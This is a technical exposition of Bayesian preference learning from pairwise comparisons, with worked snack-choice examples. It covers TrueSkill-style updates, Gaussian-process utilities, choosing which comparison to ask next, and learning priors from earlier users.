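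Suppose each snack has a flavour (sweet or salty), a texture (soft or crunchy) and a pack size (small or large), every weight starts with mean 0 and variance 1, and β = 1. If the user picks the sweet one of two snacks that differ only in flavour, the weight on "sweet" rises by 0.40 and the weight on "salty" falls by 0.40. If the user instead picks a small pack of chocolate over a large pack of crisps, all three attributes differ, and six weights move by 0.23 each. The system can't infer from this choice whether flavour, texture or size was the reason for it, so it spreads the update across all three.

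### Noise on each attribute

The term 2kβ² grows with the number of attributes that differ, whereas the general update above used 2β² for every pair. It grows because the team model gives each player a separate random error. Szczecinski and Tihon also note that the noise variance in TrueSkill is proportional to the number of players in a team. In terms of feature vectors, the noise variance is β²·δᵀδ, which equals 2β² when exactly one attribute differs.

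The number of attributes in which two items differ affects the prediction considerably. Suppose β = 1 and one item's utility is known to exceed the other's by 2. If the items differ in one attribute, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, and the system predicts that the user will choose the better item 92 per cent of the time. If they differ in eight, the standard deviation rises to 4 and the prediction falls to 69 per cent.

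The assumption means that the user's taste for each attribute fluctuates from one afternoon to the next. A craving for sugar raises the momentary value of every sweet snack by the same amount, so it doesn't affect a choice between two of them. This is a version of the correlated errors that Thurstone had in mind. When two items have identical attributes, D is exactly zero and the user sensibly has no preference. Under a fixed 2β², the user's valuations of two identical apples would differ at random.

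There is some reason to expect noisier choices between very different items. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) describes people as most reliable when the two options are a moderate distance apart, because users can hardly distinguish options that are too close and may have no basis for comparing options that are too far apart. But the paper also lists several competing rules for how noise should depend on distance. A designer who uses Guo and Sanner's model has adopted one of these rules, perhaps without noticing, because it came with a model of team games.

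### What a diagonal belief loses

Guo and Sanner call the diagonal covariance "a strong modeling assumption" and defend it on grounds of efficiency. A full matrix for one user is as easy to store here as it was for separate ratings. Speed matters more than storage, because a system that plans its questions must repeat the update for many hypothetical answers before asking each one.

After the choice between chocolate and crisps, each weight had variance 0.84, and their covariance was 0.16. A diagonal belief keeps these variances but sets the covariance to zero. The table gives the resulting variance for two combinations of the weights.

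| Combination of weights | Before the choice | Full covariance | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness plus crunch, direction (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1.68 |
| Sweetness minus crunch, direction (1, −1) | 2 | 1.36 | 1.68 |

The choice gave information only about sweetness minus crunch, but the diagonal belief reduces uncertainty equally for the difference and the sum of the two. This leaves too much uncertainty about the difference, so the next choice between these two snacks will change the estimates too much. This is the same order effect that occurs with independent ratings. The diagonal belief also leaves too little uncertainty about the apple's utility.

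The second error is more worrying because it accumulates. Suppose the user chooses between chocolate and crisps a hundred times and takes each about half the time. These choices have no bearing on the apple's utility, so its variance should still be 2, but under the diagonal belief it has dropped to about 0.07. As a result, the system learns very little when the user takes an apple over the bread roll for the first time. The diagonal update raises the apple's estimated utility by only 0.04, while the full update raises it by 0.80.

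Szczecinski and Tihon show that the diagonal Gaussian closest to the posterior by the usual measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps the posterior's variances and drops its covariances. But no diagonal Gaussian can represent correlations in the posterior.

The error from ignoring covariances depends on how the designer describes the snacks. If the two features were "sweetness plus crunch" and "sweetness minus crunch", the same choice would leave them uncorrelated and the diagonal belief would be exact. The full update gives the same predictions under either description, provided the designer converts the prior too. In a real catalogue, users compare items that differ in many combinations of features, so no single description will keep all the covariances at zero.

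A diagonal belief also doesn't record that two weights are competing explanations for the same choice. When the user took the small pack of chocolate over the large pack of crisps, the full update would have given the weights on "sweet" and "small" a covariance of about −0.05. If a later choice shows that the user doesn't care for sweet things, a preference for small packs becomes a better explanation of the earlier choice. The weight on "small" should then rise, but without the covariance it doesn't change.

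Goldberger and Rudi keep the full matrix in their work on selecting the best few items. They say it discriminates better between items but makes choosing what to ask more complex. With 70 weights, updating the belief takes a few thousand extra multiplications per choice. That is little computation for a single update, but a system that tries out thousands of possible questions must repeat it for each one.

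### When utility is not a weighted sum

All of this assumes that features contribute separately. Consider a user who likes soft sweet snacks and crunchy salty ones, but dislikes crunchy sweet snacks and soft salty ones. In a linear model, the utilities of the two liked snacks add up to "sweet" plus "soft" plus "salty" plus "crunchy", and so do the utilities of the two disliked snacks, so no setting of the weights can place both liked snacks above both disliked ones. If the app offers all four snacks equally often, the evidence for each weight cancels, and the system's variances shrink even as it ends up predicting an even chance for choices that the user makes the same way every time.

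Team games have the same weakness. TrueSkill did worse than Elo at identifying evenly matched games in Halo 2's small-team mode. Herbrich and colleagues suggest that the additive model of team performance may have been the cause, since most of those games were Capture the Flag, but they did not test this explanation.

Linear utility also fails when preferences saturate. If the user prefers 10 grams of sugar to 5, it implies that they prefer 100 grams to 10, but many tastes have a peak. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* uses an ideal-point model, in which the user has a favourite point in feature space and likes items less the further they are from it.

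A designer can repair some of these faults and keep the linear update, since u only has to be linear in θ. An extra feature for "sweet and soft together" handles the first case. Splitting sugar into bands, each with a weight of its own, handles saturation, and Guo and Sanner do this with continuous attributes such as those of houses. Even an ideal point fits. If utility is minus the squared distance from a favourite point w, then the utility of item p minus that of item q is

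2w·(p − q) − (‖p‖² − ‖q‖²)

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squares of p's features. This is linear in w apart from a known constant, so the update needs only an adjustment to t. But each repair requires someone to guess the right shape in advance, and the guesses multiply: 20 features have 190 pairwise products.

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, started with a linear model that had four hand-written features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. They then added a feature computed by a small neural network, trained separately on each driver's choices. Fifteen licensed drivers compared pairs of simulated car trajectories, first 100 pairs chosen for each driver and then a common test set of 75. The added feature raised test accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers by between 2 and 21 per cent. The exception was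 the driver whose choices the hand-written features already predicted best.

The network's inputs were the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from the other car, much the same quantities the hand-written features used. So the gain probably came from combining them better rather than from new information about the scene. Some of it may have come from retraining the linear weights at the same time.

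### Gaussian-process utilities

A Gaussian process removes the need to choose a shape. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, place the prior directly on the utilities of the items. Any set of items has jointly Gaussian utilities, and a function called a kernel gives the covariance between two items from their features. Their simplest kernel is

K(x, x′) = exp(−(κ/2)·‖x − x′‖²)

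The covariance is close to 1 for items with nearly the same features and close to 0 for very different items. The only assumption about the form of u is therefore that the user feels similarly about similar snacks. The linear model is also a Gaussian process, with the kernel xᵀΣx′. Chu and Ghahramani use the same Gaussian choice noise as TrueSkill, and their prediction has the same form, Φ of the expected difference divided by its total standard deviation.

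The two kernels differ most for items unlike any the user has compared. Suppose again that the user chooses chocolate over crisps, with κ = 1 and a starting mean of 0. Under the Gaussian process, one moment-matching update raises the chocolate's estimated utility to 0.28. A fudge three times as sweet, with features (3, 0), rises to only 0.06, and its variance stays almost exactly 1. The linear model gives 0.40 for the chocolate and 1.20 for the fudge. After this one choice, which didn't involve the fudge, an app that served the item with the highest estimated utility would serve the fudge under the linear model and the chocolate under the Gaussian process.

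Chu and Ghahramani choose the noise level and κ, which controls the kernel's width, to make the observed choices most probable after averaging over all possible utilities. They can also give each feature a separate κ, so that features with no bearing on the choices drop out of the kernel. With ten afternoons of data, these settings would be little better than guesses.

Chu and Ghahramani fit all the choices together instead of updating in one pass as TrueSkill does, so the order of the choices makes no difference. They find the most probable utilities and approximate the posterior with a Gaussian centred there, whose spread matches the curvature at that point (the Laplace approximation). Computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct items compared, and memory grows with the square. Fifty snacks are easy to handle, but going from 50 to 5,000 multiplies the time by a million.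 The linear update takes the same amount of computation for each choice however many items the catalogue holds.

Several approximations make larger problems feasible. Benavoli recommends inducing points, a small set of representative positions in feature space that stand in for all the items, so that computing time grows linearly instead of cubically. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, combine inducing points with repeated fits to random samples of the choices, which keeps the amount of computation per step fixed as the data grow. The 2005 model is still in regular use. *LILO* (2025) calls it a standard model and fits it to pairwise preferences that a language model derives from a person's written comments.

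For an app with a few dozen choices per user, the linear model often works better despite its faults. In the Gaussian process, each choice mainly improves utility estimates for items similar to the two compared. With 20 features, a few dozen choices leave most of the catalogue unlike any item the user has compared.

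## Choosing the next comparison, and tests on simulated users

So far the app has been a passive learner, meaning that it learns from whatever choices it happens to observe. It could instead be an active learner, which picks its own questions, by deciding which two snacks to show. With only a few dozen choices per user, that decision matters a lot. If the app already knows that the user loves apples and can't stand liquorice, showing the two together wastes a comparison.

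The update stays the same if the app picks each pair using only the user's earlier answers, because its pick then adds no information about the user and Bayes' rule applies as before. Passively watching the user complicates the update, because a user who walks over to the chocolate shelf reveals something about their preferences before choosing anything.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the app must recommend one snack, and recommends i*, the one with the highest expected utility. If some other snack k is really better, the user loses u(k) − u(i*). If not, the user loses nothing. The expected loss relative to k is therefore

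EL(k) = E[max(0, u(k) − u(i*))] = s·φ(Δ/s) − Δ·Φ(−Δ/s)

where Δ is the recommended item's lead in expected utility and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities.

Suppose an app holds independent beliefs about a user's utility for three snacks, with β = 1. The apple has mean 1 and variance 0.1, the chocolate has mean 0.9 and variance 0.1, and the dried mango, which the user has hardly tried, has mean 0.5 and variance 1. The app recommends the apple, whose expected loss is 0.13 relative to the chocolate and 0.22 relative to the mango. The loss relative to the mango is larger, even though the mango ranks last, because its utility is much more uncertain.

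With several rivals, the total expected loss is E[max u(k)] − max μ(k), the expected utility of the truly best item minus that of the recommended one. Goldberger and Rudi point out that a question leaves the first term unchanged on average. Asking can therefore reduce the loss only by raising the second term, and the expected value of information of a question is

the sum over answers of P(answer) × (highest mean after that answer), minus the highest mean now.

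If the app asks the user to choose between the apple and the mango, c² = 2 + 0.1 + 1 = 3.1 and t = 0.5/1.76 = 0.284, so the predicted probability that the user takes the apple is 61 per cent. If the user does, the apple's mean rises to 1.04 and the app still recommends it. If the user takes the mango, the mango's mean rises to 1.06, the apple's falls to 0.94, and the app recommends the mango instead. The apple's mean, weighted by the probability of each answer, averages 1, so all the value of asking comes from the mango answer. That value is the probability of the answer times the mango's resulting lead over the apple, or 0.388 × 0.117 = 0.045.

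The same calculation gives 0.016 for chocolate against mango and 0.006 for apple against chocolate. Comparing the two front-runners is the worst option of the three, because their utilities are already fairly well estimated and are so close that picking the wrong one would lose the user little utility.

### Guo and Sanner's formulas, corrected

Guo and Sanner use a measure that takes less computation. They treat the recommended item's expected utility as exact, so s becomes σ(k), the standard deviation of u(k) alone. They then keep only the largest expected loss, which they call the maximum expected loss, and value a question by how much they expect it to reduce that maximum.

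Their paper contains two sign errors that would trip up anyone implementing it. It prints the expected loss as Δ·(1 − Φ(Δ/σ(k))) − σ(k)·φ(Δ/σ(k)), which is exactly the negative of the correct expression:

EL(k) = σ(k)·φ(Δ/σ(k)) − Δ·Φ(−Δ/σ(k))

The sign matters because the next step takes a maximum over items, which with the printed sign would pick the item with the smallest loss. Once the loss is made positive, the value of a question must be the current maximum loss minus the expected maximum loss after the question. The printed formula subtracts them in the opposite order.

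The other error is in the variance of the difference between two items' utilities, which the paper gives as a difference of variances. Variances of independent quantities add, so the correct formula is

σ_d² = the sum of the variances of all weights that belong to only one of the two items

The equations as printed imply that the difference between two equally uncertain items has zero variance, and that for some pairs the variance is negative. These are probably errors in the write-up, since software that computed negative variances would be unlikely to have produced sensible recommendations.

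Guo and Sanner also omit the choice noise β when they predict the user's answer. In the example, they would expect the apple to beat the mango 68 per cent of the time instead of 61.

### Other ways to rank questions

In *Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization*, Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo (2025) choose the pair that maximizes E[max(u(i), u(j))], the expected utility of the better item. This rule favors pairs whose items are promising, uncertain or both. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) use expected information gain, the average reduction in the entropy of the belief about θ. Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out the belief is.

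The table applies all four measures to the three snacks, leaving out "no preference" answers.

| Pair shown | Value of information | Fall in maximum expected loss | Expected utility of the better item | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, mango | 0.045 | 0.12 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| Chocolate, mango | 0.016 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.18 |
| Apple, chocolate | 0.006 | 0.002 | 1.13 | 0.04 |

Three of the measures favour comparing apple with mango. Information gain very slightly favours comparing chocolate with mango, because the user's answer is harder to predict. Information gain counts anything learned about the user, even if it couldn't affect what the app recommends. That suits a system that will later face many different decisions, but it's a poor fit for one that only has to find a good snack.

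Guo and Sanner's measure selects the right question here but overestimates its value, giving 0.12 instead of 0.045. If the mango becomes the new favourite, their approximation treats its mean as exact and so leaves out most of the remaining uncertainty.

One-step value of information has a more awkward fault, which is that it can value every question at zero. If the apple's mean is raised from 1 to 2 and nothing else changes, there is still an 8 per cent chance that the user would get more from the mango, but a single pick of the mango lifts its mean only to 1.30, well short of the apple's. No answer to any of the three questions changes the recommendation, so all three have a value of exactly zero and the system has no basis for choosing among them. Three mango picks in a row would change the recommendation, but the rule considers only the next answer. Goldberger and Rudi describe this as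 getting "stuck" and trace it to the limited information in a binary answer. The rule that Huber and colleagues use still ranks apple against mango first.

Goldberger and Rudi's own remedy is to value any reduction in uncertainty about items near the border between selected and rejected, and to switch to the one-step rule when the budget has almost run out. They tested it on simulated evaluators, who gave thumbs-up ratings as well as comparisons of between 10 and 160 items, and measured the shortfall in utility between the items selected and the truly best ones. Their method beat the one-step rule in 23 of 24 settings, even though the one-step rule switched to their method whenever it got stuck. In 16 of those settings the one-step rule's shortfall was more than 30 per cent larger.

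They also gave the system wrong assumptions about its evaluators. In 16 of 18 cases, the shortfall changed by between −9 and +27 per cent. In the other two, it rose by 41 and 74 per cent because the evaluators were *more* accurate than the system assumed. Good items received thumbs-up more consistently than the system predicted, so its estimates of them became overconfident and it moved on to comparisons before it had rated enough of the other items.

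### Guo and Sanner's experiments

A catalogue of m items contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and a full search must consider the possible answers to each. Guo and Sanner therefore tried a restricted search over only the m − 1 pairs that contain the currently recommended item. They also tried a simple rule that simulates no answers and pairs the recommended item with the one that has the largest expected loss.

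The tests used three catalogues. One was synthetic, with 20 items covering every combination of three attributes. The other two used real data, one describing 120 personal computers with 8 attributes and the other containing 506 entries with 14 attributes from a standard Boston housing dataset. All the users were simulated. For each one, the program drew a utility for every attribute value, either uniformly between 1 and 100 or from a normal distribution whose mean it had drawn from that range.

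The simulated users followed a different response rule from the one used for inference. A user declared indifference with probability e^−|gap|, where the gap is the difference in utility, and otherwise chose by the Bradley–Terry rule. The inference used TrueSkill's Gaussian noise with a draw margin of 10. Guo and Sanner made the two rules differ deliberately, to check that the method didn't depend on users who match its response model exactly.

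On the 20-item catalogue, the mean time to choose a question was as follows.

| Method | Pairs considered | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 190 | 10.4 seconds |
| Restricted search | 19 | 1.0 second |
| Simple rule | 19 (no simulated answers) | 2 milliseconds |

The restriction barely reduced quality. After the second question, every pair that the full search picked was also in the restricted set. Guo and Sanner could check this only on the 20 items, because the full search was too slow for the larger catalogues. At the same 55 milliseconds per pair, it would need nearly two hours per question for 506 items. Even the restricted search would need about 28 seconds, well beyond the "few seconds" they set as the limit for a usable system. However, these times are based on Matlab running on a 2010 desktop, and the closed-form update takes so little arithmetic that a modern implementation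 should meet that limit.

They measured success as normalised loss, the utility the user misses by accepting the recommendation instead of the best item. They plotted the average loss over 20 trials against the number of questions, up to 20. The methods based on value of information did best throughout. The restricted search was among the best methods on all three catalogues, and its average loss fell with every additional question. Twenty trials is a small sample for distinguishing methods with similar losses.

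The simulated users were also easier to learn from than their description suggests. Two weights drawn uniformly between 1 and 100 differ by 33 on average, and under the Bradley–Terry rule a user answers wrongly less than 1 per cent of the time when the gap is only 5. For two random items that differ in one attribute, the simulated user answers wrongly about 0.8 per cent of the time and declares indifference about 2 per cent of the time. Well-chosen questions tend to involve closer items and so produce more errors, but the simulated user is still far more consistent than one who takes the chocolate on two afternoons in ten. The experiments were a much more severe test of how the method handles a wrong draw margin than of how it handles noise.

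The tests on simulated users show that the method can find a good item quickly when the user has an additive utility over the listed attributes and reports it honestly, apart from occasional random mistakes. Guo and Sanner could measure the loss only because their program had generated the true utilities, which nobody can do for a real user. None of the simulated users favoured whichever item came first, chose out of habit or cared about an attribute missing from the list. Errors of that kind consistently skew the answers in one direction, so asking more questions wouldn't average them out.

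### Passive and active learning

In some circumstances, a system that can't choose its questions will never learn the weights. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) prove this in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* for linear utilities whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. They distinguish predicting which of two new items the user prefers from estimating the weights θ to within a chosen distance.

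Suppose the user never makes a mistake, and in every randomly drawn pair one snack is both sweeter and crunchier than the other. Anyone with non-negative weights takes that snack, whether they care mostly about sweetness or mostly about crunch. A system could observe a million such choices and predict the next million perfectly without learning which of the two the user cares about more. The proof uses two users with very different weights who make identical choices, so any estimate of the weights must be badly wrong for at least one of them. Prediction is much easier because, without noise, the number of choices needed grows only in proportion to the number of features divided by the acceptable error rate, provided the new pairs come from the same source as the old ones.

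An active learner can escape the trap by asking about trade-offs. Suppose there are two features, sweetness with weight s and crunch with weight 1 − s. The learner first offers one unit of sweetness against one unit of crunch, and the answer shows whether s is above a half. If it is, the learner offers a third of a unit of sweetness against one unit of crunch, which tests whether s is above three quarters. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so ten answers confine s to a range of about 0.001. Ge and colleagues show that, for m features and precision ε, on the order of m·log(√m/ε) questions are enough.

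This requires a learner that can construct any pair of options. A snack app can only compare snacks in its catalogue, which may not include one with exactly a third of a unit of sweetness and no crunch.

With noisy answers, their algorithm asks each question many times and takes the majority answer. This is efficient in theory, because the number of questions grows only polynomially, but it is impractical. With two features, standard Bradley–Terry noise and a precision of 0.05, the user may favour the right option on a borderline question only 51.2 per cent of the time, and the proof requires more than 25,000 repetitions. It also assumes that repeated answers are independent, whereas a real user would remember the last answer and would probably quit long before the end.

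Noise can help the passive learner, because the rate of mistakes reflects the size of the utility gap, even for one-sided pairs. Ge and colleagues cite an earlier proof that passive data can recover θ under the Bradley–Terry model when the pairs vary enough in every direction, and they extend it to a wider class of noise models. Gaussian noise helps a TrueSkill-style system in a similar way, but this help depends on the noise assumption, which matters much less when the system asks well-chosen trade-off questions.

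### More recent tests

Later methods look further ahead or fit more flexible utilities. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) plans several questions at a time with Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo. The search simulates many possible sequences of questions and answers and mostly explores the promising ones. The users in this study were simulated too, although some of the items came from real data sets.

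In one of two kinds of test, Wang and colleagues measured how well the inferred utilities agreed with a simulated user's true preferences when up to 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. On their first data set, the agreement score (1 is perfect) fell from 0.936 with no wrong answers to 0.856 with 30 per cent. A rival method, which keeps only the utility functions compatible with the answers, did better with no wrong answers, scoring 0.959, but it had lost its advantage by 10 per cent and fell to 0.799 at 30 per cent.

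The other test compared ways of choosing questions, using 6 to 10 items and two to eight questions. The tree search left less uncertainty than six other methods. This is a weaker result than greater accuracy, because lower uncertainty is useful only if the model behind it is roughly right. The same applies to TrueSkill's variances, which keep falling.

Huber and colleagues tested their rule with a Gaussian-process utility on design problems with three to nine competing objectives. They measured regret, the gap between the best achievable utility and the utility of the recommended design. The simulated decision-makers answered 12 to 30 random comparisons and then 50 chosen ones, making no errors in the main runs. In separate runs, they made mistakes in about 15 or 30 per cent of comparisons among the very best designs, and regret kept falling, but more slowly.

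Huber and colleagues also let the system finish with a menu of 4 or 16 designs instead of one recommendation. The menu helped most when the system had asked few questions or the answers were noisy. It leaves the final choice to the person, who may know things about their own tastes that 80 comparisons did not reveal.

Handa and colleagues had already tried Bayesian question selection on real people in 2024, with about 40 participants for each method. They wanted to learn which news articles a person would like. GPT-4 proposed ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by likely importance. A Bayesian model then picked the pair of feature combinations with the highest information gain, and GPT-4 turned it into a question in plain English with example articles. After five minutes of questions, each participant chose between 15 pairs of real *New York Times*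 articles.

The system was scored on how well it predicted those 15 choices, with extra credit for improving early. Questions picked by information gain led to better predictions than pairwise questions that GPT-4 wrote on its own. Given the same questions and answers, the Bayesian model also predicted better than GPT-4 did, though it may not outperform the much stronger language models available now. The participants' true utilities were unknown, so Handa and colleagues could score the system only against further choices. If a participant clicked on celebrity gossip in both halves of the study and later regretted it, predicting the second click still counted as correct.

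## Learning the prior from earlier users

Most of the worked examples started a new user with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every weight because those numbers are convenient. An app that has already served thousands of people can choose a better starting estimate. If nearly all of them liked sweet snacks, the next user probably will too, and the app can use that before the user has chosen anything.

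### What a good prior does for a new user

Suppose earlier users' weights on sweetness had a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.75, with β = 1. One app uses that distribution as its prior for a new user, and another uses the usual prior, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The user is about to choose between a sweet snack (sweetness 1) and a plain one (sweetness 0). The first app calculates the probability that the user will choose the sweet snack as Φ(1/√(0.75 + 2)), or 73 per cent, and the second calculates it as 50 per cent.

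If the user takes the plain snack, the uninformed app's mean drops to −0.46, and the app now predicts that this user will avoid sweet things. The informed app's mean drops only to 0.45, and the user would have to take the plain snack three times in a row to bring that mean below zero. Keeping the mean positive after one such choice is justified because roughly seven in ten people in this population who pass up one sweet snack still place a positive weight on sweetness.

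The prior matters less as the user makes more choices. Let θ̂ be the estimate from the user's own choices alone, with an error variance of v, and let m and S be the mean and variance of the prior. If the error is Gaussian, the posterior mean is

(S·θ̂ + v·m) / (S + v)

After about eight choices between a sweet and a plain snack, v falls to 0.5. The prior mean still has a weight of 40 per cent at that point, which falls to 6 per cent after about eighty choices.

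With several features, m is a vector and S is a covariance matrix, which can also represent correlations between tastes. Suppose the average weights on sweetness and crunch are both 0 and their variances are both 1, but people who like sweetness tend to dislike crunch, so the covariance is −0.6. A new user picks chocolate over a bread roll, which differ only in sweetness. The estimated weight on sweetness rises by 0.46, and the negative covariance lowers the weight on crunch by 0.28. A diagonal covariance matrix, like the one Guo and Sanner use, can't represent this correlation.

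### Estimating the prior

The model now has two levels. Each user's weight vector θ is a random draw from N(m, S), a Gaussian that describes the whole population, and the user's choices then depend on θ through the choice model. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model. The app can't just average the earlier users' weights, because it never observed them, so it alternates between estimating the users and estimating the population:

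1. Using the current m and S as the prior, compute each earlier user's posterior mean μᵢ and covariance Σᵢ from that user's choices.
2. Set m to the average of the μᵢ.
3. Set S to the average of Σᵢ + (μᵢ − m)(μᵢ − m)ᵀ.
4. Repeat until m and S stop changing.

This procedure is an instance of the expectation–maximisation algorithm. If the posteriors in the first step are exact, no round can make the observed choices less probable under the model. Gaussian approximations remove that guarantee, though the procedure usually still converges. The app should compute the posteriors by refitting the stored choices, because the one-pass update depends on the order of the choices, and that would affect m and S.

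Suppose the app has four earlier users and models one feature, sweetness. Estimated from each user's choices alone, the weights on sweetness are −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, each with an error variance of 0.5. The app starts from m = 0 and S = 1. Each posterior mean then lies two-thirds of the way from 0 to that user's estimate, which gives −0.33, 0.33, 1.00 and 1.67, and each posterior variance is 0.33. The average of the means is 0.67, and their average squared distance from it is 0.56. The new S is 0.33 + 0.56 = 0.89.

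| Round | m | S |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.75 |

The four estimates have a variance of 1.25. Estimation error accounts for 0.5 of that, which leaves 0.75 as the estimated variance from real differences between the users. The posterior variance in the third step is easy to forget. Leaving it out in this example makes S shrink every round until it reaches zero, and the app then treats all its users as identical.

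Empirical Bayes treats the final m and S as though they were known exactly. With four earlier users this is rash, because m has a standard error of 0.56. A fully Bayesian treatment places a prior on m and S and includes the remaining uncertainty about them in the new user's prior. Uncertainty about m alone would raise that prior's variance from 0.75 to 1.06. With thousands of earlier users, the two approaches give nearly the same prior.

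A single Gaussian may also be the wrong shape for a population. In *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026) estimated individual tastes from the wine purchases of 23,721 customers of an online retailer in Taiwan. For bottles costing between 16 and 31 US dollars, the estimated coefficients formed two humps, one for customers who favoured that price range and one for customers who avoided it. A Gaussian fitted to these coefficients could peak between the humps, where there are few customers, so a mixture of two Gaussians would fit better.

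The same data contain correlations that S can store. Coefficients for neighbouring premium price ranges were correlated at about 0.5. The coefficient for the 16-to-31-dollar range had a correlation of −0.35 with the one for 63 to 94 dollars, so the retailer can learn something about a customer's taste for expensive bottles from one purchase of a cheap one.

### Errors that all users share

What m represents depends on the data used to estimate it. In *Utilities as Random Variables* (2000), Urszula Chajewska and Daphne Koller estimated a distribution of utilities from a database of utility functions previously elicited from other people. Gambles are one way to measure such utilities. An interviewer offers a person a choice between an apple for certain and a gamble that yields their favourite snack with probability p and their least favourite otherwise, then adjusts p until the person has no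 preference. If the person has no preference at p = 0.7, the apple's utility is 0.7 on a scale where the least favourite snack is 0 and the favourite is 1.

People also make mistakes about gambles, but probably different ones from those they make at a vending machine. If the two methods give very different averages for the same population, at least one of them is biased.

Most apps have only their earlier users' choices. Suppose an app shows every user a large photograph of each sweet snack, and the photographs add 0.6 to the momentary valuation of one unit of sweetness without changing how much anyone truly values the snack. The users' true weights on sweetness have a mean of 0.4, but their choices depend only on the true weight plus 0.6, so a population with a mean of 1 and no photographs would choose in exactly the same way. Since the choice model has no term for photographs, the alternating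 procedure settles on m = 1.

Adding similar users makes the estimate m more precise but leaves it wrong by 0.6. With the four earlier users, m has a standard error of 0.56, so the true mean of 0.4 is about one standard error away. With 10,000 users, the standard error falls to 0.011, and the true mean is more than 50 standard errors away. If the photographs affect some people more than others, the average effect enters m and the variation enters S, which then overstates how much people's tastes differ.

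A new user who sees the same photographs would end up with the same error under any prior, and the learned prior only gets the estimate there sooner. But for someone who orders by voice and never sees the photographs, the learned prior adds error that wouldn't otherwise be there. This user's choices are unbiased, but after about eight of them the estimate is still 0.24 too high because the prior was learned from earlier users' biased choices.

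Some shared errors do not act like a constant added to a weight. For the general case, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proves that when no setting of the utilities can reproduce the observed choices, fitting the Bradley–Terry model amounts to finding the choice probabilities closest to the observed ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Maximum-likelihood estimates of m and S behave the same way when there are many users. The learned prior is therefore a distribution over the weights that best predict choices, which may differ from the weights people would endorse.

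*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) reports simulations in which the true weights were known. Some simulated respondents decided by their top priority and used the next one only to break a tie, but the fitted model assumed that they weighed all their priorities together. Over 40 runs, the model gave the top priority more than its true weight. If most of an app's users decide this way, m will give too much weight to whatever they most often put first.

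The designer needs information from outside the choices to separate taste from the effect of the photographs. The designer can remove the photographs for a random group of users and compare the two estimates of m, or use a joint prior over utilities and choice rules to build in an assumption about how people choose.

### Borrowing from similar users

If the app knows a few facts about each user, such as age or working hours, it can use them to set a new user's prior mean instead of starting from the population average. The facts go in a vector z, and θ is modeled as a draw from N(Az, S), where the matrix A converts the facts into expected weights. In the alternating procedure, the second step becomes a regression of the posterior means on the users' z vectors, and the third step measures spread around each user's predicted mean.

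Collaborative filtering compares users by their choices instead. If two people have agreed about twenty snacks and one of them likes a snack the other hasn't tried, the other will probably like it too. The usual method is matrix factorisation, which gives each item a short list of numbers v and each user a list w of the same length, and sets

utility = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v_C·w_C

This is the linear model again, with v in the role of x and w in the role of θ. Here the system infers the item features from patterns of agreement among users, instead of having a designer write them down. It can therefore pick up a quality the designer never thought to record, provided many users respond to it.

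Matchbox (2009), a recommender by David Stern and two of TrueSkill's inventors, Ralf Herbrich and Thore Graepel, combines both sources of information. It maps the known features of users and items into a common space of a few "traits" and predicts that users will like items whose traits match their own. Like TrueSkill, it keeps Gaussian beliefs and updates them by message passing.

The crowd model of Simpson and Gurevych learns directly from pairwise choices. It adds a consensus utility t(x), shared by everyone, to a sum of products like the one above. In their example of book recommendation, one component might be a ranking of science-fiction novels, and each user's w for it would measure how much that user agrees with the ranking. Gaussian-process priors tie the components to features of the items and the users, so the model can make predictions for new people and books. Sorting users into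 groups is simpler, but it works badly for two people who agree about one genre of music and disagree about the rest.

The consensus serves as m, giving a user with no history a sensible starting point that favours popular items. Estimating personal deviations at the same time also improves the consensus, because otherwise a few eccentric raters can distort the score of an item that few others have compared. Simpson and Gurevych report that modelling personal deviations improved predictions of the consensus, and vice versa, on a data set in which people judged which of two arguments was more convincing. However, their method can remove a bias only if users differ in it, because a bias that everyone shares becomes part of the consensus.

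The Taiwanese wine data give some idea of how much pooling helps. Chen and colleagues combined known attributes (region, grape and price) with collaborative-filtering factors. For each customer, their model recommended ten categories of wine that the customer had not bought in the training data. They then checked these recommendations against purchases on held-out days.

| Method | Share of new purchases among its ten recommendations |
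|---|---|
| Attributes and factors together | 9.1% |
| Most popular categories | 7.6% |
| Attributes only | 3.8% |
| Factors only | 3.4% |

The combined model performed best, but each of its parts alone did much worse than recommending the same popular wines to everyone. Chen and colleagues note that a few well-known regions, such as Bordeaux and Burgundy, dominate the Taiwanese market, which makes recommending popular wines unusually hard to outperform.

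### Correlations that pairwise choices can hide

Collaborative filtering relies on correlations between tastes, but some data contain no information about them. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove this for a correlated probit model. In this model, the utilities of n items at the moment of choice are a single draw from a joint Gaussian, and the person chooses the available item with the highest utility. The variation in utilities includes both differences between people and momentary noise.

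Choices cannot reveal every feature of that Gaussian, because adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves every choice unchanged. The theorem therefore fixes the origin and scale by assuming that the utilities always sum to zero and their variances sum to n. It also assumes that no other exact linear relation holds among the utilities. Even then, with three or more items, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances produce the same choice probabilities for every pair.

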